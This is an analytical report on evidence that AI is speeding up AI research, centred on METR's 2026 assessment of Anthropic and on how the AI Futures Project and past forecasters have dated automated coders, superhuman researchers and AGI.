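The most detailed evidence comes from one company, Anthropic. METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. The staff interviewed about 15 employees and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, along with data on training compute, algorithmic efficiency, headcount and staff surveys. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, so it relied on Anthropic's scores for them.

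Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The team had not expected much acceleration, because ideas get harder to find and progress depends heavily on compute. Doubling the pace would therefore probably take a large increase in some other input.

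The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which includes models the company has not released. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Including unreleased models raises this figure. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, which finished training between July and October. Anthropic had estimated an acceleration of 1.7 times in the system card for Haiku 5.5 (the technical report published with the model). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR got a higher figure because it included newer models. With only the public models, one could still argue that there was a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview and no lasting change of pace. Mowshowitz calls this a valid claim in *AI R&D Is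 Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, even though he always doubted it.

The 95% interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). When METR tried other assumptions about how the difficulty of the benchmark tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well.

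An invented example shows how much that assumption matters. Say a company's best models score 100, 110 and 129 in three successive Octobers. The annual gain rises from 10 points to 19, an acceleration of 1.9 times. But the size of the second gain depends on the analysts' estimate of how much harder the hardest tasks are. If those tasks are closer together in difficulty than the analysts estimated, the second gain might be only 11 points, and the acceleration would be 1.1 times. The problem is worst when few tasks still challenge the best models, which is increasingly true of Anthropic's benchmarks.

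METR also got a lower figure, 1.4 times, when it included models from all developers. It offers two explanations. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, making the later rise look too steep. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case including their scores could distort the result.

### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

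METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. A company can also speed up for other reasons, but METR is confident that it can rule out faster growth in training compute.

If the pace has risen from 1 to 1.9, the increase is 0.9. Attributing 80% of that to AI gives

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72

AI alone would then have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. The result varies a good deal within METR's own range.

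| Total pace, compared with before | If AI causes half the increase | If AI causes 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.15 times | 1.24 times |
| 1.9 times | 1.45 times | 1.72 times |
| 3 times | 2 times | 2.6 times |

The 1.9 in this calculation is an average for the whole period since October 2025, while the 80% concerns the acceleration in October 2026. METR thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025, so 1.7 describes recent months better than it describes the whole year.

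One of those possible causes is hiring, which a researcher at Anthropic told METR was probably the biggest factor. Brinsa reports that the company's staff did not agree on how much AI contributed. The 80% is therefore the weakest of METR's main numbers. It is a subjective estimate based partly on evidence that readers can't see.

### What outsiders can't check

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published version, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that this makes METR's work harder to check. He argued in a post quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details were commercially sensitive and would show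 other companies how to go faster. He also promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis in the coming weeks.

METR controlled its own conclusions and could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague reviewed that person's work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions. These arrangements are better than a company assessing itself, but the published findings are closer to expert testimony than to a study that others could repeat.

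In August, Anthropic was more modest in public than in private about how much AI was speeding up its research. In its public risk report, it wrote that the speedup was significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

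METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low. But METR thinks those models may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. After reading the November assessment, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, went further and said Anthropic appeared to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

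The assessment would have three limits even if all the evidence were public. The AECI covers only tasks that a program or another model can grade, so research that depends on judgment may have sped up much less. The assessment also covers only one company, which can accelerate by catching up with its competitors while the industry's best models improve at the same rate as before. Finally, Anthropic's baseline may have been unusually slow. For example, if Anthropic gained 10 points a year during the baseline period while its competitors gained 13, a new pace of 19 points a year would be 1.9 times its earlier pace but only about 1.5 times theirs.

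METR could also be underestimating the acceleration. Some of the growth rates it saw had risen further in recent months, and the AECI has at times grown more slowly than AI's effects on real work.

### Why 12-fold productivity is not 12-fold progress

Employees' estimates are far higher. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff estimated in October that the best internal model made them, on average, about 12 times as productive. A few months earlier, their average estimate for Claude Mythos 5 was about half that.

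These are estimates of uplift, meaning how many times faster people work with AI help than without it. Even if they are accurate, the company's progress also depends on everything that AI doesn't speed up. For example, if an experiment used to need ten days of a researcher's work and ten days of waiting for a model to train, speeding up only the researcher's work would still leave the ten days of waiting.

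| Uplift on the researcher's work | Days of work | Days of waiting | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | 1 time |
| 6 times | 1.7 | 10 | 1.7 times |
| 12 times | 0.8 | 10 | 1.8 times |
| Unlimited | 0 | 10 | 2 times |

The jump from 6-fold to 12-fold uplift saves less than a day. The general formula, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law, is

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

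where f is the share of the original time that AI affects and s is the uplift on that share. With f at one half, the overall speed-up can never exceed two. That this resembles METR's estimate is a coincidence of the invented numbers. If AI affected 90% of the time, a 12-fold uplift would speed up the whole project 5.7 times.

Researchers can avoid some of the waiting by running several experiments at once, until they run out of chips. According to Brinsa, one researcher told METR that some ideas used to go untested because each could take a day or two to code, and that staff now try far more of them with AI's help. But people presumably skipped the ideas they thought least promising, so ten times as many experiments should produce less than ten times as many discoveries.

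The estimates may be inaccurate. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, since staff voted with emoji and probably gave the question little thought. In METR's 2025 trial, developers believed AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down. In a May 2026 review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about risk because of its sample size, its framing and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers.

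Uplift is also getting harder to measure accurately. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026), Becker, Rush and colleagues explain that some developers now run several AI agents at once, which makes measurements of the time spent on any one task unreliable. METR had also cut the pay in its newer trial from $150 an hour to $50, which may have changed who took part.

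Counting output avoids the problem of self-reports, but output can grow faster than productivity. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and says that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a note that predates the November assessment, METR argues from the same eightfold increase that the true uplift for Anthropic's researchers is plausibly more than twofold. These figures conflict less than they seem to, because twelvefold is the speedup staff perceive, eightfold is the increase in code merged, and about twofold is the increase in the pace of model improvement.

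### How much of the research AI does itself

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index measures the share of the company's research that Claude leads. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic put that share at under 1% in February and 26% in August. People still supervise the research Claude leads, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

The speed-up depends partly on how much Claude helps with the work it doesn't lead. If Claude did 26% of the work in no time and gave no help with the rest, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). METR's higher figure is plausible because AI also helps people with the other 74%, and staff told METR that most of the acceleration comes from this kind of assistance. AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers described "signs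 of life". This is consistent with Claude leading a quarter of the research if the parts it leads are the more routine ones.

The index has risen quickly, from 1% to 26%, and Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027. But we can't tell from the rise so far how hard the last quarter of the index will be.

OpenAI said in September that it had built an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that works under human direction on well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This description seems generous given OpenAI's own figures. By October, its agents succeeded at 35% of research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) adds that people had to intervene in over half of the successful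 ones. A system that fails at most tasks of this length can still be useful if its attempts are cheap to run and its failures are easy to spot. OpenAI's next target is an automated researcher, which would need much less supervision, by March 2028.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested agents on complete research projects. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished NeurIPS papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had a similar outcome.

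Two projects are too few to establish a success rate, and both models are older than GPT-6 Astra and the unreleased models METR considered. But the pattern fits newer evidence. In the November tests by Kinniment and colleagues, models could complete very long programming tasks but could not design a useful AI evaluation, which is a common research task. AI seems to be removing the engineering bottleneck much faster than it is reducing the need for someone to judge whether a result is any good.

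### Whether the acceleration can sustain itself

A pace that doubles once brings AGI forward much less than a pace that keeps rising. For the rise to sustain itself, each improvement in AI must speed up research by more than it uses up the easy ideas. Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discuss a paper that models this feedback in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a July 2026 note listed by METR. (Recursive self-improvement is AI improving the AI that then makes the next improvement.)

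Suppose staff and compute stay constant, the first doubling in the efficiency of AI methods takes 12 months, and each doubling makes AI-assisted research 1.5 times as fast. Suppose also that the next doubling requires more research than the first, because the remaining ideas are harder to find.

| Extra research needed for each new doubling | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
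| 1.3 times as much | 12 months | 10.4 | 9.0 | 7.8 |
| 1.7 times as much | 12 months | 13.6 | 15.4 | 17.5 |

AI speeds up research by the same amount in both rows, but the feedback sustains itself in the first and fades in the second. A measured doubling of the pace of research is therefore consistent with either outcome. Anthropic has also been adding staff and compute, which would keep progress going for a while even in the second case.

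Several estimates over time would help to distinguish a one-off jump from a pace that is still rising. Anthropic put its acceleration at no less than 1.5 times in the system card for Opus 5.5 and at about 1.7 times in the one for Haiku 5.5, and METR then estimated 1.9 times. These figures suggest that the pace is still rising, but they all estimate the change since 2025, with newer models added each time, and don't measure separate periods. Still, the newest models make a one-off jump less likely.

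METR saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, data or compute, including compute for experiments, would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. METR is not confident in this conclusion, and its understanding of these bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. Progress could also continue without accelerating further.

Much of the best-known scepticism predates this evidence. Kirgis and colleagues published their case studies in July 2026, the same month as Whitfill and Cunningham's note. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz cites this as one of the forecasts that the assessment made out of date, though the top of Greenblatt's range is still at the edge of what METR considers unsurprising.

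Naam asked in September, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, why the public data showed so little sign of an intelligence explosion, and he read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. He could not have known the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models. OpenAI's figures through October also count against that reading, because its agents' success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks has doubled since March. His doubts about reliable work are better supported, because the length of task that OpenAI's agents can finish 80% of the time has hardly changed. If a researcher has to check everything an agent does, the checking becomes the new bottleneck.

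## Models that simulate the automation of AI research

Several groups have built simulations in which each improvement in AI affects how quickly the next one comes, rather than extending a past trend. Astral Codex Ten reports that when Davidson added this feedback to a compute model in 2023, the median forecast moved from 2053 to 2043.

### The loop as two equations

Let Y be the progress made so far, counted in years at the old pace, and let p be the current pace as a multiple of the old one. Then

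Y next year = Y + p

p = 1 + kY

The strength of the feedback is k. AI's help with research raises it, and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas lowers it. If k is zero, the result is an ordinary trend line. The table uses invented values of 0.1 for weak feedback and 1 for strong feedback.

| End of year | No feedback | Weak feedback | Strong feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.1 | 3 |
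| 3 | 3 | 3.3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 4.6 | 15 |
| 5 | 5 | 6.1 | 31 |

If AGI needs ten years of progress at the old pace, it arrives after ten years if there is no feedback, during the eighth year if feedback is weak, and during the fourth if it is strong. The columns are identical after one year, and after three years weak feedback is still hard to distinguish from none. A forecaster therefore has to choose k, or a similar parameter, before there is much data to estimate it from.

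### AI 2027 and the curve that reached infinity

The best-known forecast of this kind is AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo founded the group after leaving OpenAI. In the scenario, coding agents greatly speed up AI research in 2027, AI passes the human level in the middle of that year, and superintelligence follows by early 2028, as summarised in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of the scenario's co-authors. The appendices contain numerical forecasts, as AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) explains.

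The scenario was faster than its authors' median forecasts. One of them says in *It looks like AI 2027 was posted on April 3rd, 2025?* that its timeline was close to the year most of them considered most likely, 2027 or 2028. A reader replied that writing a story by repeatedly choosing the most likely next event makes the whole story too fast. Suppose a project has ten steps, and each most likely takes one month but has a 30% chance of taking six. A story in which every step takes its most likely time would last ten months, but the project would take 25 months on average.

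The timelines model behind AI 2027 estimated when a "superhuman coder", an AI better at programming than a company's best engineers, would arrive. One of its methods extrapolated METR's time horizons and gave substantial weight to superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, titotal objected that this curve reaches infinity at a finite date almost regardless of the starting data.

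The arithmetic is simple. If the first doubling takes d months and each later one takes 10% less time, an infinite number of doublings takes

d + 0.9d + 0.81d + … = d / (1 − 0.9) = 10d

If the first doubling takes six months, the horizon becomes infinite after five years, whether it starts at an hour or a second. The table shows how long the horizon takes to reach a working month.

| Horizon today | Every doubling takes six months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
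|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 3.7 years | 2.7 years |
| 1 minute | 6.6 years | 3.8 years |
| 1 second | 9.6 years | 4.3 years |

On the superexponential curve, a forecaster who believed that AI could do only one-second tasks would still expect it to do month-long tasks in just over four years. The forecast depends mostly on the assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, and nobody had measured that figure.

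The authors replied that the curve has to reach infinity eventually, because an AI that outperforms people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog questioned the underlying assumption that human and AI performance both rise in straight lines as a task gets longer, because nobody has an independent scale for performance. Even if the authors are right that the curve must bend upward at some point, their argument is no reason to expect the bend in the next few years.

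Eli Lifland, who led the work on the model, released a revised version in June 2025. titotal thought it fixed some of the problems but not most of them. Lifland also defended publishing a flawed model, arguing that it was the least bad one available and that it let critics see where the dates came from, which is how titotal found the fault. *The practical value of flawed models*, a response to the critique, largely accepts it. Its author had already found the superexponential curve suspicious and set its probability to about zero when trying out the code.

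### How the AI Futures Model works

The group replaced this model in December 2025 with the AI Futures Model, which simulates the research process in more detail.

1. Training compute multiplied by software efficiency gives effective compute, which determines how capable the AI is.
2. More capable AI can do a larger share of coding tasks, so the company has more coding labour.
3. Coding labour and the compute set aside for experiments determine how many experiments the company can run.
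4. "Research taste", the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments, determines how much the company learns from each one.
5. What it learns raises software efficiency, which returns the simulation to step 1. Each further gain takes more research than the last.

In August 2026 the group added a delay, because a company has to train a new model before it can benefit from better software. The delay makes the fastest simulated accelerations less likely.

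The model's output is a probability distribution for each of several milestones:

- **Automated Coder (AC):** the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- **Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR):** a company would rather rely on AI alone than have the best human researchers without AI.
- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI):** AI is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

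TED-AI is the closest of these to AGI, and the AI Futures Project uses the two terms interchangeably in its charts. TED-AI is a stricter standard than most definitions of AGI, which don't require AI to beat the top experts in every field.

Once AI has automated coding, the speed of progress in the simulation depends heavily on research taste. Lifland currently estimates that research led by one of the best human researchers makes four times as much progress as research led by a median one. In the December version, his settings gave a 38% chance that improvements in taste alone would keep progress accelerating without more compute. In the other runs, the acceleration eventually faded, though many still reached superintelligence quickly.

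### Three ways to date the Automated Coder

The simulation can't produce a date without an assumption about how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. The original version used METR's time horizon to set this, but nobody knows how long a horizon would be enough. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) also acknowledge that people disagree strongly about whether to assume superexponential growth, and that this choice can lead to vastly different predictions. This concedes much of titotal's criticism.

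They therefore added two alternatives and now prefer coding uplift, which is uplift for software engineers alone. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so they assume that the amount above 1 grows exponentially. If uplift is now u, its value at the Automated Coder is U, and the amount above 1 doubles every d months, the wait is

d × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

In August Kokotajlo put u at 2, d at five months and U at 20, which gives 21 months. The other rows of the table each change one of his numbers.

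| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time | Uplift at AC | AC arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2028 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | November 2027 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | September 2028 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2029 |

The shorter doubling time comes from surveys of Anthropic's employees, corrected for an unusually strong model. The 32 comes from the median case of the full simulation, and 1.2 is about the higher of the two estimates from METR's follow-up trial. None of these changes moves the date by much more than a year, so this method is more robust than extending a superexponential time horizon.

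The doubling time is the weakest input. Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of 1.25 in September 2025 and about 4 in April 2026. The earlier figure is a median among heavy users of Claude's coding tool and the later one is a geometric mean from a different survey, so part of the rise could come from the change in method.

The third way uses the revenue of the leading AI developer, which has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If an Automated Coder corresponded to ten times today's revenue, it would be about a year away at the August pace of 15 points a year. Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on prices and on how much compute a company uses for customers instead of research, and nobody knows how much a company with an Automated Coder would earn.

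All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which made him somewhat more confident. The agreement is only modest support for those dates, since the same person chose the settings for each method and all three use the same projections of effective compute. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its forecasters may have been subconsciously biased toward settings that confirmed their existing views.

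### Later dates, then earlier ones

| Published | Forecast |
|---|---|
| 2025, AI 2027 model | Superhuman coder in December 2028 (Lifland's own median was 2030) |
| December 2025 | AC in May 2031, superintelligence in July 2034 |
| April 2026 | AC in mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) |
| August 2026 | AC in November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Halstead) or January 2030 (Lifland) |
| November 2026 | SAR in 2027 (all the authors) |

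*AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* (一色, 2026), an article on the Japanese site ＠IT, reports the December dates as its central ones and attributes the delay to physical limits such as electricity and chips. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, the group itself says that full automation of coding moved three to five years later largely because, in the new model, AI speeds up research less before that point.

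Kokotajlo's own AC median was late 2029 at the time. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved it to mid-2028 and moved Lifland's by a similar amount.

By August, Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts were more than two years apart, although both used the same model. They differed much more on when the chance of an Automated Coder would reach 90%, which Kokotajlo put at April 2030 and Lifland at October 2070. Lifland had pushed his dates later to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, thought the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 was too confident and lowered it to 60%.

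### The November 2026 update

On 10 November, five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) changed their forecast sharply in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They all now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027 and give a 35% to 65% chance that TED-AI will arrive before 2028. Previously, Lifland's median for the Superhuman AI Researcher was about 2030, and Kokotajlo gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

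These dates assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. The group is calling for such a slowdown, so its forecast is about what is technically feasible, not whether governments and companies will allow it.

The biggest reason for the change was METR's assessment. Lifland and colleagues take it to imply that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast, which puts the real world five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. In August they had judged the real world to be behind the scenario. They then used several methods to forecast when the Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive.

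| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' reports of uplift exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift for each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| A simple model by Tom Davidson | Some time in 2027 |
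| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |

The first method gives either the earlier or the later date, depending on how it treats uncertainty in its settings. The fourth gives July if AI did no meaningful research a year ago, and December if employees' reports of earlier uplift are accurate. The date from Davidson's model depends on the disputed assumption that better software can sustain the acceleration without more hardware.

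For the last row, the group runs the simulation many times with different settings and discards every run in which AI's contribution in November 2026 doesn't match METR's figure. In most of the remaining runs, AI had the research taste of a median human researcher by September. This is doubtful. A preliminary evaluation by P-Zero Research found that Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste, but only on tasks with checkable answers, and models did badly when METR asked them to design AI evaluations. When the group also required runs to show a speed-up of 1.2 times in May, the forecast moved later.

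Most of these six methods rely on data from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than six independent results would be. But the latest date any of them gives is mid-2028, and several leave out further acceleration from automation. The conclusion that dates should move earlier therefore seems better supported than the specific year 2027.

### A forecast that its own model considered unlikely

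In August, even the most aggressive version of the model, Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November. Either the model was badly wrong or METR's figure is too high.

Suppose a forecaster fully trusted the 4% and thought METR's findings ten times as likely if the true speed-up was at least 1.7 than if it was lower. The probability of a speed-up that large would rise to

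(0.04 × 10) / (0.04 × 10 + 0.96) = 29%

The ten is invented, but the example shows that someone who accepts the 1.7 must either consider METR's evidence much stronger than that or stop trusting the August model. Lifland and colleagues mostly stop trusting the model, which is reasonable given how often they have had to revise it. But they then use the same model, with the failed runs removed, to produce the earliest date in the table. They looked for the cause of the failure but reached no strong conclusions. Until they find it, nobody can tell whether the remaining runs are right about 2027 or only matched one number by luck.

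That number is uncertain. At the low end of METR's range, AI alone would speed up progress by a factor of only about 1.24, which would fit the August forecasts much better. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, explains that METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI partly because hiring, new data or a breakthrough could have started it but not kept it going this long. Anthropic redacted most of METR's reasoning on this point. One sceptic quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) wrote that METR's report "is missing too much". Ajeya Cotra, who finds the report alarming, also wants far more concrete evidence.

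Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under". He would be surprised, though not shocked, to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slows development. He thinks many people are now updating on evidence they should have accepted months ago, and he worries that some are overreacting. His estimate isn't based on a simulation, but it allows more room for METR's figure to be wrong.

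Paul Christiano's forecast is similar in spirit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes him as giving "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down. By superintelligence, Christiano means AI that is much better than people at almost everything. He cites METR's assessment and AI's recent performance on research problems in mathematics and computer science. In his lectures, published by Christiano and Wiblin, he says that any probability of an AI takeover, a related risk, is a subjective opinion with no quantitative model behind it. His one-in-three estimate appears to be the same kind of number. It can't confirm the AI Futures Project's forecast, because the two rely on much of the same evidence.

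The strongest data against a 2027 date come from other companies. In November Naam compared the AI 2027 scenario with OpenAI's records of real research tasks. He found that the length of task OpenAI's agents finish 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than the scenario implies, and he says the gap between forecast and reality is widening. He used little or no Anthropic data because the company hasn't published comparable figures, so his finding doesn't contradict METR's. Both could be true if AI speeds up research mainly by helping people but still fails at most long tasks when working alone. But a Superhuman AI Researcher has to work without people, so Naam's evidence is more relevant to that milestone than a measured speed-up of the whole company.

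### Can compute hold the loop back?

Economists have a general reason to doubt that progress will keep accelerating. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones argued in 2017 that growth may depend less on what people can do well than on what is essential but hard to improve. In AI research, that could be experiments, because a company with a million automated researchers would still have to wait for its chips to test their ideas.

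The usual way to model this is to combine research labour L and compute K as

research = (½L^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The value of ρ determines how easily labour and compute can replace each other. Economists usually quote the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). When compute is held fixed, as in the table, it eventually becomes a bottleneck if σ is below 1, but extra labour can keep speeding up research without limit if σ is 1 or more.

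| Elasticity σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times as fast | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0.8 | 2.7 times | 5.3 times | 16 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 times | 30 times | No limit |

With ten times the labour, the fastest row is less than two and a half times as fast as the slowest, but with 100 times the labour it is 15 times as fast. Data from the early stages of automation therefore aren't enough to determine what happens later.

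Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate σ in 2025 from the spending of four AI companies. One version of their analysis found that labour and compute can easily replace each other. Another, which accounts for experiments having to grow along with the largest models, found that they can't. The disagreement matters because ideas that work in small experiments sometimes fail in large ones. Whitfill and three others wrote METR's assessment of Anthropic, according to The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap*, so the assessment team included someone who had studied this bottleneck closely.

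Epoch AI's GATE model, also from 2025, applies the feedback to the whole economy. AI automates some tasks, the extra output pays for more chips and research, and these allow AI to automate more tasks. The feedback slows because investment gets more expensive when companies expand too quickly, and because the tasks that only people can do limit the value of the rest. Many settings still produce much faster growth than any economy has sustained. But the user has to enter the effective compute needed for full automation, so GATE has the same central unknown as Cotra's model.

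The AI Futures Model includes compute for experiments, and its early dates depend partly on how tight the group assumes this bottleneck to be. Halstead also worries that a simple model leaves out steps that have to happen one after another, so in a quarter of his runs he sets a minimum of six months between the Automated Coder and TED-AI. He also makes an adjustment in the other direction, because the model doesn't include AI speeding up the design and production of chips.

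Christiano accepts that machine learning is messier than mathematics and depends more on compute, but he sees "no evidence" that progress will slow within four years, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). Anthropic's 1.7-fold speed-up is compatible with either view of the bottleneck. The formula above gives that speed-up if AI has multiplied research labour sixfold and σ is 0.5, which caps the speed-up at 2, or if AI has only tripled research labour and σ is 1, which sets no cap. Anthropic's employees report an uplift of about 12, which would favour σ = 0.5 if the figure were reliable.

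## How past forecasts have turned out

New evidence contradicted the August version of the AI Futures Model after three months. Older forecasts provide a longer record, but predictions of AGI itself can only be scored so far if their dates have passed, and those were all too early because AGI has not arrived by most definitions. Forecasts of narrower results, such as a test score by a given year, can prove too early or too late, so they are more useful for finding a bias.

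### Early predictions of human-level AI

In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky later said the magazine had misquoted him. Nothing close to AGI existed by either date.

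People remember these predictions because they were bold, which makes them a poor guide to what the whole field believed. In 1972 the British researcher Donald Michie asked 67 computer scientists how long it would take computers to reach adult human intelligence, and the median answer was 50 years.

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tried to study the record more systematically. Their database held 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, and they reduced each of the 95 that gave a date for human-level AI to a single year. They then tested two popular jokes about forecasters. The first, that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from dying, was false, since only 12 of the 55 predictions they could check fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. There was some support for the second, that AI is always 15 to 25 years away, which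 is soon enough to make the work seem important but too far off for a wrong forecast to embarrass anyone. Of the 95 predictions, 34 were for 16 to 25 years ahead.

Because of a spreadsheet error, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) also reported that experts and non-experts made almost identical predictions, a result many people still cite. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, explains that they had apparently misread a column recording how each person arrived at a prediction as a record of who was an expert. As a result, people such as Ray Kurzweil and Hans Moravec appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong published new figures.

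| Who made the prediction | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The habit of predicting AI in about 20 years is strongest among people who work on AGI and fairly weak among other AI researchers, although Armstrong calls the data "incredibly sparse". This habit is weaker evidence against current forecasts than it seems. Simon's 20-year forecast in 1965 was wrong, but the same forecast in 2010 would have pointed to 2030, which many forecasters now consider plausible.

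Armstrong and Sotala had better arguments that don't depend on the spreadsheet. They pointed out that AGI forecasters don't get quick feedback, and that steady work is much easier to predict than a new insight. They gave a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as an example of an insight whose timing nobody could predict.

### Forecasts that were too slow

Go is the classic case of AI progressing faster than forecast. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the best Go programs of the time, guessed that a computer might beat a top professional in about ten years, but it happened in two.

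More formal tests followed. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, paid professional forecasters to predict scores on MATH, a set of school competition problems. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters and AI experts estimated the chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The LEAP panel later made forecasts about FrontierMath, the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench Pro and METR's 80% time horizon. In October 2026 Todd, who sits on the panel, published a comparison of its forecasts with what happened.

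| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Steinhardt's forecasters: 12.7% on MATH by June 2022 | 50.3% |
| 2022 tournament: 2.3% (superforecasters) or 8.6% (experts) chance of Olympiad gold by 2025 | Gold-medal standard in July 2025 |
| Todd: 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd: 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
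| LEAP experts: 80% time horizon of 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| AI Impacts respondents: a major unsolved mathematics problem in about 2054 | Apparently September 2026 |

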